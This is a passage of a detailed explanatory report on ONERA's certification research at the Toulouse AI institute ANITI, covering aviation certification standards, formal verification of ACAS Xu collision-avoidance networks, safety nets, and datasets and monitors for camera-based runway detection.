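# ONERA's work on certifiable AI at ANITI, the Toulouse artificial intelligence institute

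## What are ONERA and ANITI, and how do they work together?

ONERA, France's national aerospace research centre, is a public body that works on aircraft, space and defence and has a site in Toulouse. ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is a research and training programme in artificial intelligence that universities, research organisations and companies in the Toulouse area run together. ONERA is a partner in ANITI, and its main contribution is a research chair on certification, which Claire Pagetti, an ONERA research director, has led since 2019. Certification is an authority's acceptance of evidence that a system, such as an aircraft, meets the safety regulations. The chair's members study what evidence an authority could accept for software that contains a neural network, a function whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's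 instructions.

### ANITI's history and money

ANITI originated in the national AI strategy that the French president announced in March 2018. The government invited research sites to apply for a new label, Interdisciplinary Institute for Artificial Intelligence (3IA). On 24 April 2019, it gave the label to Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, on the advice of an international jury led by Aude Billard of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. The state committed 75 million euros to the four institutes over an initial four years. Public partners and private partners each had to contribute at least as much again, for a total of at least 225 million euros, according to the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019). The Toulouse institute was to concentrate on transport, the environment and health. Its first scientific director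 was Nicholas Asher of IRIT, the city's computer science institute, according to CNRS, the national research organisation.

The institute's initial theme was "hybrid AI", the combination of machine learning with symbolic and formal methods, which use explicit rules and logic. The hope was that this would give better guarantees of reliability than learning alone. *ANITI*, the University of Toulouse's presentation of the project, lists ONERA among more than fifty partners, in alphabetical order and without identifying founders. The other partners include Airbus, Thales and IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology institute where companies and public laboratories share projects.

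From 2019 to 2024 ANITI grouped its chairs into three programmes. "Acceptable AI" covered law, ethics, economics and fairness, and "collaborative AI" covered robotics, neuroscience and how people and machines work together. Serge Gratton and Grégory Flandin jointly directed the third, "certifiable AI", which had eight chairs. Most of these were mathematical, on subjects such as large-scale optimisation and game theory, and only Pagetti's chair, CertifAI, studied certification itself.

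In June 2023 the government opened a second and larger competition, for "AI Clusters". The four existing institutes were assessed first and skipped the preselection round. They appeared before a committee of sixteen. *IA Cluster*, an account of the process by the national research agency (ANR), lists its co-chairs as Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence company Helsing. Russell had also sat on the 2019 jury. By 19 December 2023 all four institutes had a favourable recommendation, two of them only after the committee had told them to resize their plans. The state then cut the programme's total budget from 500 to 360 million euros and shortened the projects from seven years to five, so candidates had to submit further material in April 2024. The prime minister signed the decision on 4 November 2024. ANITI is now one of nine clusters,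 with "trustworthy AI" as its theme.

Only part of ANITI's money comes from this competition. *Artificial And Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute* (Gratton and Redon, 2024) describes a planned budget of 90 million euros, including 20 million from the research agency and 20 million from academic partners. Industry was to contribute 30 million and the region 10 million, but these two sums were still targets. The paper reports about 300 people at the institute, including 120 doctoral students and 50 engineers on secondment.

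The cluster's chairs last four years. ANITI received 51 proposals and says it awarded 18 chairs, but its own breakdown adds up to 19: eight individual chairs, three "synergy" chairs with several leaders, six industrial chairs and two for researchers from abroad. Gratton and Redon also counted 19, so that is probably the right figure. Neither count includes the holders' names, and it is unclear whether ONERA staff lead any cluster chair besides Pagetti's.

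### What an authority asks of aircraft software

In ANITI's *New approaches for the certification of AI based systems in civil aeronautics* (2019), Pagetti's team described certification as the evaluation of an argument. The manufacturer has to convince the authority that a system, with its architecture, settings and protective measures, meets a set of objectives.

Under ARP4754, the guideline for aircraft systems, engineers start by listing the functions of the aircraft. They ask what would happen if each one failed, and derive safety requirements for the systems underneath. Under DO-178C, the guideline for software, they refine these requirements until each is precise enough to program, and record which requirement each part of the code serves. Then they test the program against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, either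 a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. The amount of work depends on the damage a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major and D for minor ones.

The team's own example from 2019 was a system that locates a vehicle on an airport using two cameras, a satellite receiver, motion sensors and a certified map. The dangerous failure is an undetected position error, because it can lead to a collision. The team classed it as hazardous, which means that no single fault may cause it and its probability must not exceed one in ten million per flight hour. Engineers have established methods for dealing with broken hardware and ordinary programming errors, but the cameras posed a different problem. Smoke, low light or reflections on water can mislead the part of the system that tracks movement from images, and the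 team noted that it can go wrong even in good conditions. They compared this with a passenger in a stationary train who sees the train on the next track leave and feels that his own is moving backwards. At that stage they had listed such hazards but not yet estimated their probabilities.

A learned function adds to the difficulty, because the chain from requirement to code breaks at several points. Nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a runway looks like, so developers supply thousands of labelled images, which become part of the specification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the consequences. The weights of a trained network, the numbers that determine its output, have no meaning that an engineer could trace to a requirement. Measuring test coverage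 is pointless, because every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent. Good results on the test data do not prove that the network will work well on unfamiliar data. The network may also behave slightly differently on the aircraft, which runs it on more limited hardware and with different tools than the developers used for training.

One way to address the missing specification is to define the conditions under which the component is designed to work, known as its operational design domain (ODD). For a camera system, the ODD could cover distances to the runway, weather, lighting and a list of airports. Developers use it to decide what data to collect and what to test. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats anything a model does with an input from outside its ODD as unintended behaviour. A person or device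 must therefore detect in flight when the aircraft has left the ODD.

### ED-324 and the European rules

Since August 2019 a joint working group of EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, an American standards body, has been preparing guidance to fill the gap. EUROCAE calls the group WG-114 and the document ED-324, while SAE calls them G-34 and ARP6983. Manufacturers, authorities and universities take part. The two chairs of WG-114 come from Airbus and Thales, and according to ANITI several members of Pagetti's research chair are active in the group.

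ED-324 leaves ARP4754 and DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer between them. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run, treated as a single unit for assurance. Engineers usually draw development as a V, down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. ED-324 puts two Vs side by side to make a W. In the first, the developers write requirements for the constituent, collect and check the data, split it into training, validation and test sets, and then train and verify the model. In the second, they turn the trained model into software or hardware under the existing guidelines and must show that it has kept its performance. The whole process is called "learning assurance", and it provides grounds for confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the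 model will also perform on new data.

The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that no longer change once they are in service. Developers cannot use it if the safety analysis calls for a level higher than C. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the working group had not agreed on levels A and B. This limit matters for ONERA's work because a hazardous failure, such as the unnoticed wrong position in the team's 2019 example, normally calls for level B.

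SAE's first ballot on ED-324 ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE put the draft out for public comment that August in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The group was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, are to follow in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) feared the document would come too late for its own rulemaking, and that the FAA found too much in it about the development process and too little about evaluating the finished model.

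EASA's rulemaking is a separate process. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie it to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply these specifications to the individual domains of aviation in 2026. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments or published the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

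In the meantime, applicants work from EASA's "concept papers", which set out what the agency expects. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment from June to August, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) insisted that AI must not lower safety expectations and that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk. The agency currently accepts no learned components at levels A and B.

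Neither the industry's guidance nor the European rules were final in the autumn of 2026. Some approvals are still possible because the FAA proceeds case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm.

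### CertifAI and CertifEmbAI

Pagetti's first chair, CertifAI, belonged to the 3IA period. Its successor in the cluster, CertifEmbAI, adds "embedded" to the name and has two Airbus researchers as joint leaders.

| | CertifAI (2019–2024) | CertifEmbAI (cluster) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Claire Pagetti (ONERA) | Claire Pagetti (ONERA), Mélanie Ducoffe and Adrien Gauffriau (Airbus) |
| Other ONERA members | Kevin Delmas, Charles Lesire | Kevin Delmas |
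| Toulouse laboratories | Jérémie Guiochet (LAAS), Thomas Carle (IRIT) | Jérémie Guiochet (LAAS), Thomas Carle (IRIT) |
| Companies | Airbus, CS Group, NXP | Airbus, Airbus Helicopters, CS Group |
| Doctorates | Iryna De Albuquerque Silva, Iban Guinebert | Noémie Cohen, Anthony Faure-Gignoux |
| Postdoctoral researcher | Joris Guérin | none listed |

LAAS is a CNRS laboratory for robotics and computer systems, CS Group a software company and NXP a maker of computer chips.

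ANITI gave CertifAI two main tasks: the safe implementation of machine learning on new processors, and the formal verification of safe behaviour at the level of the whole system. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set. The projects closely followed the needs of the future standard, and ANITI's *Theme 6* (2020) maps them onto the working group's draft process to show where each would contribute. Guinebert's doctorate, with money from NXP and the region, concerned a multi-processor chip for cars with a built-in neural-network block. He was to find out how this block can fail at random, how such a failure affects the rest of the chip, and how the "safety manager", the component that supervises the platform, would have to change. Guérin worked on monitors that watch a network while it runs, using the emergency landing of a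 drone as his test case. The 2020 plans also included a doctorate with Airbus on a certified programming framework for machine learning. CS Group lent the chair an engineer, Mohammed Belcaid, to work on algorithms for certifiable deep learning.

The CertifEmbAI chair works on neural networks from their design to their execution on aircraft. Its members want designers to consider the hardware and later verification when choosing a network's architecture, since a suitable choice can shorten both deployment and proof. They contribute to SONNX, a safety profile for a common file format for trained models, so that different software interprets the same model in the same way. They also extend formal verification from small networks to computer vision, and design monitors for the cases that proof does not cover. To run networks on aircraft hardware in a predictable time, the chair has a code generator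 called ACETONE. Industry supplies four use cases: ACAS Xu, which is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, camera-assisted landing, emergency landing of drones, and defence against hostile drones. For camera-assisted landing, members of the chair contribute to LARD, an open dataset of runway images.

Both current doctorates run from 2023 to 2026 under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs the doctoral student with a state subsidy and a public laboratory supervises the research. Students divide their time between the two, and the company has a say in the subject. Cohen works on formal verification for networks with very large inputs, such as images; Ducoffe and Christophe Gabreau of Airbus supervise her with Pagetti and Xavier Pucel. Faure-Gignoux studies whether a network still produces usable outputs when the avionics equipment it runs on fails. CS Group planned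 a third CIFRE doctorate, and Airbus Helicopters planned a further thesis.

Airbus now has a larger role. Ducoffe and Gauffriau collaborated in CertifAI and now lead CertifEmbAI, which is one of ANITI's industrial chairs. ANITI expects the company to contribute substantial money to a chair of this type. Robotics has a smaller role than it did in CertifAI. Lesire, who published on the software architecture of autonomous robots during CertifAI, is not a member of CertifEmbAI.

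### ONERA among the other partners

In 2019 Pagetti's team hoped to work with several other chairs. They wanted to discuss "assurance cases", structured written arguments that a system is safe, with Leïla Amgoud, holder of the chair on argumentation, and legal questions with Céline Castets-Renard, holder of the chair on law and accountability. Both belonged to the acceptable AI programme. Certification also raises the questions of who is responsible for a learned function after an accident and what counts as a convincing argument for its safety. No joint result has turned up, and neither name appears in CertifAI's list of publications. By 2020 the team had reported collaborations with Rachid Alami's robotics chair and with DEEL.

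DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), an IRT Saint Exupéry project within ANITI, proved the more important link between ONERA and ANITI. Its certification working group brought together eleven partners from aviation, cars, railways and energy for two days every month. Airbus, Continental, Renault, Safran, SNCF and Thales were among the partners that lent engineers for a fifth of their time, and a smaller core team spent more than half its time on the work. Pagetti and Delmas took part for ONERA. The group's first aim was for specialists in certification and machine learning to learn about each other's fields, and for people from the four industries to compare their rules. The group also tested methods on use cases, including ACAS Xu.

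The group's best-known product is a 2021 white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, on the main obstacles to justified confidence in systems that contain machine learning. ANITI lists it among CertifAI's publications. Gauffriau and Gabreau of Airbus were already contributing to the group in 2019, so much of the later cooperation between Airbus and ONERA in CertifEmbAI relies on people who had already worked together in the group. Bezzecchi and colleagues name the white paper among the documents considered by the working group writing the ED-324 standard, along with AMLAS, a British method for assuring autonomous systems, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles.

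## Can a neural network be proved to do what it should?

A proof requires an exact statement of what the network should do, and for most learned functions nobody can write one. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an exception, because a standard set of tables gives the right answer for every situation on a fine grid. Pagetti's chair began with the small networks that imitate these tables and later moved to camera images, for which no such tables exist.

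### ACAS Xu and its networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu uses seven quantities to choose an advisory: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can carry on, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. For each grid point, the tables hold a score for every advisory, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

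The tables occupy 2 to 4 gigabytes, depending on the source, while avionics computers typically have a few hundred megabytes of memory. Researchers at Stanford therefore trained neural networks to approximate the tables. They divided the time to loss of vertical separation into nine intervals and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations of interval and previous advisory. Each network takes the remaining five quantities, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons and produces five scores. All 45 networks fit into less than 3 MB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). But a network also produces answers for inputs that lie between the ones anyone has tested. Katz and colleagues considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters run in earlier work insufficient to rule out faults.

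### How a verifier bounds a network

A verifier works on a whole box of inputs, defined by an interval for each input. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, covers the infinitely many inputs in the box in a single pass by calculating for each neuron an interval that is certain to contain its value. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 0.5), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1. The sum is smallest at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where it is −1.5, and largest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it is 1.5. After the ReLU, the neuron's value lies in [0, 1.5]. The next layer takes this interval as input, and the process repeats up to the scores.

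These bounds are always valid but often too wide to be useful. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2·x1 − x2), which lies in [0, 2], and the two neurons' values are the scores of two advisories. The second score can never be lower than the first, because it comes from the same sum without the 0.5 subtracted. But interval arithmetic does not track that both scores depend on the same x1 and x2, so the bounds allow a first score of 1.5 and a second of 0. The verifier can then only return "unknown". The bounds also tend to get looser from layer to layer.

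One remedy is to cut the box into smaller ones. Another is to use a method such as DeepPoly or CROWN, which tracks linear relations between neurons and inputs. This gives tighter bounds but needs more computation. Exact solvers examine both cases of a ReLU, zero or positive. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2^300 combinations, but Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, postpones these splits and avoids most of them. They used it to prove for 41 of the 45 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. This took about four and a half days of computing, and the solver timed out on the other four networks. For another property, it found an input for which a network's output did not match the table. Researchers still test new verifiers on these networks, for example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural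 Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

The chair has its own verifier, DECOMON, which Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus developed. It is an approximating tool like DeepPoly, and it converts networks written in Keras, a common machine-learning library. It also provides ready-made properties so that Airbus's data scientists can use formal methods more easily. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a slide deck by the chair, describes DECOMON as open source and already in use in Airbus's business units.

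### The safety net

Properties like those in *Reluplex* cover selected situations. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, considered them too few for certification. The team, which included Pagetti and members of the DEEL certification group, took the tables themselves as the requirement and combined the networks with a fallback. The design works as follows:

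1. The engineers cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners. In 87 per cent of the boxes there is only one. Where a box straddles a border between advisories, any advisory found at a corner counts as correct.
3. A verifier determines which advisories the network could give anywhere in the box. If all of them are on the list, the box is proved. DeepPoly went first and needed about a quarter of an hour; two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then spent two to three days on the boxes it had left undecided.
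4. The unproved boxes go into a "safety net" together with their table entries. In flight, a check module first looks for the current situation in the net. If it is there, the table entry decides, and otherwise the network does.

A poor network therefore makes the safety net larger, but the system still follows the table just as closely. Aircraft designers already use approved fallbacks of this kind for other equipment.

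The 2021 experiment assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude and flew at fixed speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the intruder. This leaves three dimensions and 304,000 boxes. By 2023 the chair had also let the speeds vary, which gives five dimensions and about 36.8 million boxes. It compared the original Stanford networks with three alternatives:

| Networks | Proved, 3 dimensions | Time | Proved, 5 dimensions | Time |
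|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 84% | 5 days | not reported | over a year |
| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | not reported | over a month |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

How a network is trained evidently affects proof time more than the share of boxes proved. The "deellip" networks have constrained weights, which limit how quickly the output can change with the input. This probably explains why their bounds are easier to compute. Ducoffe recommended such constraints again in slides for ANITI (2024) on surrogate networks, which stand in for slower calculations. In the slides, she put the "stability accuracy" of current models at only about 40 per cent.

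The "adversarial" networks leave about 7 per cent of the 36.8 million boxes unproved, or 2.4 million. The 2021 design stores two corners per box at four bytes per coordinate, which is 40 bytes in five dimensions. Storing the unproved boxes would therefore take about 97 MB, before any table entries and for aircraft at the same altitude only. These boxes are also unlikely to be the harmless ones. In the 2021 work, the exact solvers were needed mainly where ACAS Xu orders a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks agree with the table in only 57 to 70 per cent of the states that require a manoeuvre. Average agreement is still high because at long range the answer is nearly always "clear of conflict". The paper objects that a safety net uses up part of the memory saved and complicates the design, and it proposes compressing the tables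 with decision diagrams instead.

The safety net's main attraction for certification is the argument it allows. Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case with 120 elements, in which agreement with the table serves as evidence that the system meets its requirements. They also recorded a possible objection, that standardised data might not be enough to show conformity, and answered it with simulations comparing the hybrid system with the real tables. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues turned the reasoning into reusable patterns for the future ED-324 standard in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022). They warned that the patterns might have to change because the standard was still a draft.

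### The German follow-up

In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They complained that the French team had not disclosed the details needed to reproduce its results, and they released their own networks, tables and training code so that others could rebuild their safety net. Their test cases were HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance.

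They ran each network at every grid point and stored every point where it was wrong, so their method needs no verifier. The horizontal networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the points on average and the vertical ones at 97.77 per cent. With the stored exceptions, the horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB (a MiB is about 5 per cent more than a megabyte). Exceptions make up nearly all of the vertical system's size, and the team estimates that a more compact file format would reduce it to about 20 MiB.

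Checking points is much simpler than proving boxes, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on the grid. The system must therefore round the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point before it consults the safety net or the neural network. The French proof covers every value inside a box, and the original tables interpolate between grid points. Christensen and colleagues left continuous inputs for later work.

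The memory savings also look larger than they are. The study compares its systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table belongs to the much larger ACAS Xu. HCAS has only about 2.15 million grid points and VCAS 36.5 million. If the system rounds to the grid anyway, a plain list storing the correct advisory in one byte per point would take about 2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, less than either safety net in its present form. Christensen and colleagues caution that their sizes are not estimates for a production system. For instance, HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS Xu would have roughly 10,000 times as many states in each part of the problem.

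The study gives sizes of 122 to 218 MB for the French networks, whereas the chair's slides give 3 MB for the networks that replace the tables. The confusion goes back to the 2021 paper, which puts the 45 Stanford networks at 150 MB. In their published shape, each of these networks has 13,305 parameters, so all 45 need only about 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter, and the two new shapes that the French team selected are no larger. The paper also calls a safety net of about 4 kB one order of magnitude smaller than the networks, which would be impossible if they filled 122 MB. The 3 MB figure is therefore the credible one for the weights, and the larger figures are probably a mistake in the units.

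### Does agreement with the table prevent collisions?

A system that reproduces the table also reproduces any bad advice in it. Proving that two aircraft do not collide requires analysing the network and the movement of the aircraft together, as a closed loop, because each advisory changes the flight path, which changes the network's next input.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) did this for the Stanford networks without a safety net. Clavière worked at Collins Aerospace, and Pagetti was a co-author. Their program starts with a small box of possible positions and headings. It computes a region certain to contain the aircraft during the next second, bounds the network's scores to find which advisories are possible, and follows each advisory through the following second. If no region touches a 500-foot circle around the drone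 before the intruder is out of range again, the starting box is safe.

The team divided the starting situations into 198,764 boxes and split difficult ones up to two more times. After about 12 days, the program had proved 90.3 per cent of the situations safe. It did worst, at about 75 per cent, when the intruder approached from the left or right rather than from straight ahead. The remaining 9.7 per cent are unproved but may still be safe, because the regions are larger than the places the aircraft can reach. But the assumptions were favourable. Both aircraft were at the same altitude and kept constant speeds, the intruder flew straight, and the controller received exact positions.

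Results about a network can differ from results about the aircraft that follows its advice. Some networks for a small-drone version of the system change their advice after a slight change in the input, yet closed-loop analysis shows that they still avoid collisions. The early ACAS Xu networks satisfy most of the properties tested with Reluplex, but a drone that follows their advice does collide in some encounters. A certification case would need evidence about both the network and the aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, is among the newer work that tries to remove the time limit from proofs about the aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*, by Boniol, reports that a doctorate on verifying the ACAS Xu networks is under way at ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace school in Toulouse.

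### Proofs about images

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000. Also, no table gives the right answer for every image. The ONERA and Airbus researchers therefore chose a more modest property, stability, which means that if a network finds the runway in an image, small changes to the image should not stop it from finding the runway.

The network marks the runway with a rectangle. The usual measure of its accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. If the rectangles have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1), or 1/14. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) calls a detection stable if the IoU stays at or above a threshold, here 0.5, for every permitted change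 to the image.

Their method first uses an existing verifier to compute an interval for each of the four coordinates of the predicted rectangle, then turns these intervals into a lower bound on the IoU. Ordinary interval arithmetic does the second step badly, for the same reason as with the two neurons above. Suppose the true rectangle is 10 by 10 and the predicted one is identical except that its right edge may fall up to 2 short. The real IoU is then between 0.8 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.67 to 1.25 because it treats the predicted area and the shared area as independent, although here they are equal. Cohen and colleagues noticed that the IoU always rises as a coordinate approaches its true value and falls as it moves away, whatever the other coordinates are. The lowest IoU must therefore occur at one of the extreme combinations of coordinates, so the program only has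 to compare these. This gives the exact minimum for the given intervals and adds negligible computing time compared with the first step.

The team tested the method on 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 synthetic images from LARD, the open runway dataset. The runway images showed Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from about 0.3 to 1.1 nautical miles away. The detector was a small network with three convolutional layers that outputs a single rectangle. With CROWN for the first step, the method proved these shares of the runway images stable:

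| Change to the image | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise in each pixel | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The improvement over interval arithmetic is large, but the image changes considered are tiny. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one step of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. The noise is a fraction of a step and the brightness change is one or two steps, far less than a cloud or a low sun would cause. A brightness change of 0.002 still lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 in an image taken far from the runway. Cohen and colleagues suggested using a fallback at such distances, or training that rewards provable stability. They did not settle how far away the detection should be stable or what threshold an authority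 should require.

Finding the runway is the first stage of locating the aircraft. A second network then finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. Other researchers had proved full stability for a comparable network only up to noise of 0.00000001, and Cohen and colleagues noted that the combined system could not tolerate more than that.

Since then, verifiers have slowly moved closer to the detectors that engineers use. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, that proposes 845 rectangles per image. The developers of the α,β-CROWN verifier proposed this benchmark and, to make proofs feasible, gave it a much smaller core network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) proves properties of networks that locate key points on an aircraft in images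 partly covered by patches. The share of proved cases holds up when the patches lie in the background but falls quickly as more of them overlap the aircraft. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, said in July 2026 that formal verification of detectors was still not applicable to large models and datasets.

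## How can a runway detector be tested and monitored?

So far, formal verification can guarantee a runway detector's answer only for tiny changes to an image. Most of the evidence must therefore come from tests on a suitable set of images and from runtime monitors, which are separate components that reject doubtful inputs or outputs during flight. ONERA researchers have worked on both.

Airliners can already land automatically. But Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, explain that the existing systems are expensive to install and reduce the number of landings per hour, so airports use them only in bad weather. In good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway. A camera system could take over this task, for example in a future airliner with a single pilot. It would calculate the aircraft's position in three stages:

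1. An object detector, which is a neural network, draws a rectangle around the runway in the camera image.
2. A second network finds the runway's four corners in the part of the image inside the rectangle.
3. An ordinary geometric calculation derives the aircraft's position from the corners' places in the image and their known geographical coordinates.

This design follows one by the Swiss company Daedalean. The resulting position estimate does not depend on radio landing aids or directly on satellite navigation, so the aircraft can combine it with data from other sensors as an independent measurement, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes. The datasets and monitoring experiments concern the object detector. It is not yet known how accurate each stage must be for the final position to be good enough.

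### From an approach cone to requirements on images

Runways carry standard markings: a line at the threshold, a row of stripes called the "piano", the runway number and, 300 metres beyond the threshold, two blocks that show pilots where to aim. But these standards don't specify how a runway will look in an image. From several kilometres away, the markings can disappear and leave only a four-sided shape, which a stretch of motorway can also have. Closer in, the surface, tyre marks, season and light all change the pixels. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) first describes the valid inputs as the infinite set of all images that could occur during a landing. It calls this description "unexploitable", since it gives developers nothing to check a dataset against.

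Engineers can, however, state in numbers where the aircraft is and how it is tilted. The team, which included Pagetti and researchers from Airbus, therefore defined the ODD as an approach cone with limits on six quantities. It took these limits from the LARD dataset. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, revised them:

| Quantity | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km before the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km before the threshold |
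| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | up to 4° either side | up to 3° either side |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | up to 10° | up to 24°, and 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll (wings tilted) | up to 10° | up to 30°, falling to 15° and then 10° |

The near end of the original cone lies about 150 metres past the threshold, where a forward-facing camera can no longer see the start of the runway. Yet the same ODD requires the whole runway to be in view. The LARD 2.0 cone removes this conflict by ending before the threshold. Bougacha and colleagues describe their cone as tighter, but it is tighter only at the near end and in its lateral angle.

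The original ODD also requires a runway with a piano, an aircraft inside the cone of only one runway, and clear daylight. The team limited the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced the images, cannot simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes.

Translating the cone into images is partly a matter of geometry. One matrix converts the coordinates of the runway's corners into positions relative to the camera, and another projects these positions onto the image. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,024 pixels wide has a focal length of 512/tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. If the threshold of a 45-metre-wide runway is 6 kilometres away, it appears about 7 pixels wide (887 × 45/6,000). These calculations give the possible positions, shapes and sizes of a runway in the image.

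Other features need expert judgement. If a primary feature such as the four-sided shape or the main markings is missing, the object is not a runway. Secondary features, such as a control tower or tyre marks, can support a detection, but the detector must also work without them. Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should have no influence, so developers should correct a detector that relies on them. The team also proposed listing features that rule out a runway, such as the cars on a motorway. These lists cannot be exact because the visible features change with distance.

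Finally, Cappi and colleagues applied four data quality requirements from the draft ED-324 process to LARD:

| Requirement | Question | Finding for LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Are synthetic images close enough to real ones? | Left for future work |
| Completeness | Do the images cover the ODD? | Positions fill the cone; airports from around the world |
| Representativeness | Does each quantity have the right distribution? | Training and test sets are similar; few images show large runways |
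| Accuracy | Are the labels correct and unambiguous? | Software projects the known corners onto synthetic images |

Some of these checks are weak. For representativeness, the team assumed that the test set reflected the ODD and compared the training set with the test set. This shows that the two sets resemble each other, but not that either resembles real landings. The completeness check showed that the images fill the cone, but not that they stay inside it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared 12,212 training images with the limits and found only 64 per cent inside. The generator adds random variation around the middle of each range, which probably pushed many values past the limits.

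The chair found similar gaps in its drone-defence use case. According to slides from ANITI, the available images covered only part of the ODD, and the drones' positions in them were biased. The team extended the data so that the drones were spread evenly across the image.

### What LARD 2.0 changed

The training set in the first version of LARD consists of 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set contains 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways and 103 real frames from landing videos, which the team labelled by hand. Synthetic images take much less work to label because the software can label any number of views of a runway once someone has recorded its corners.

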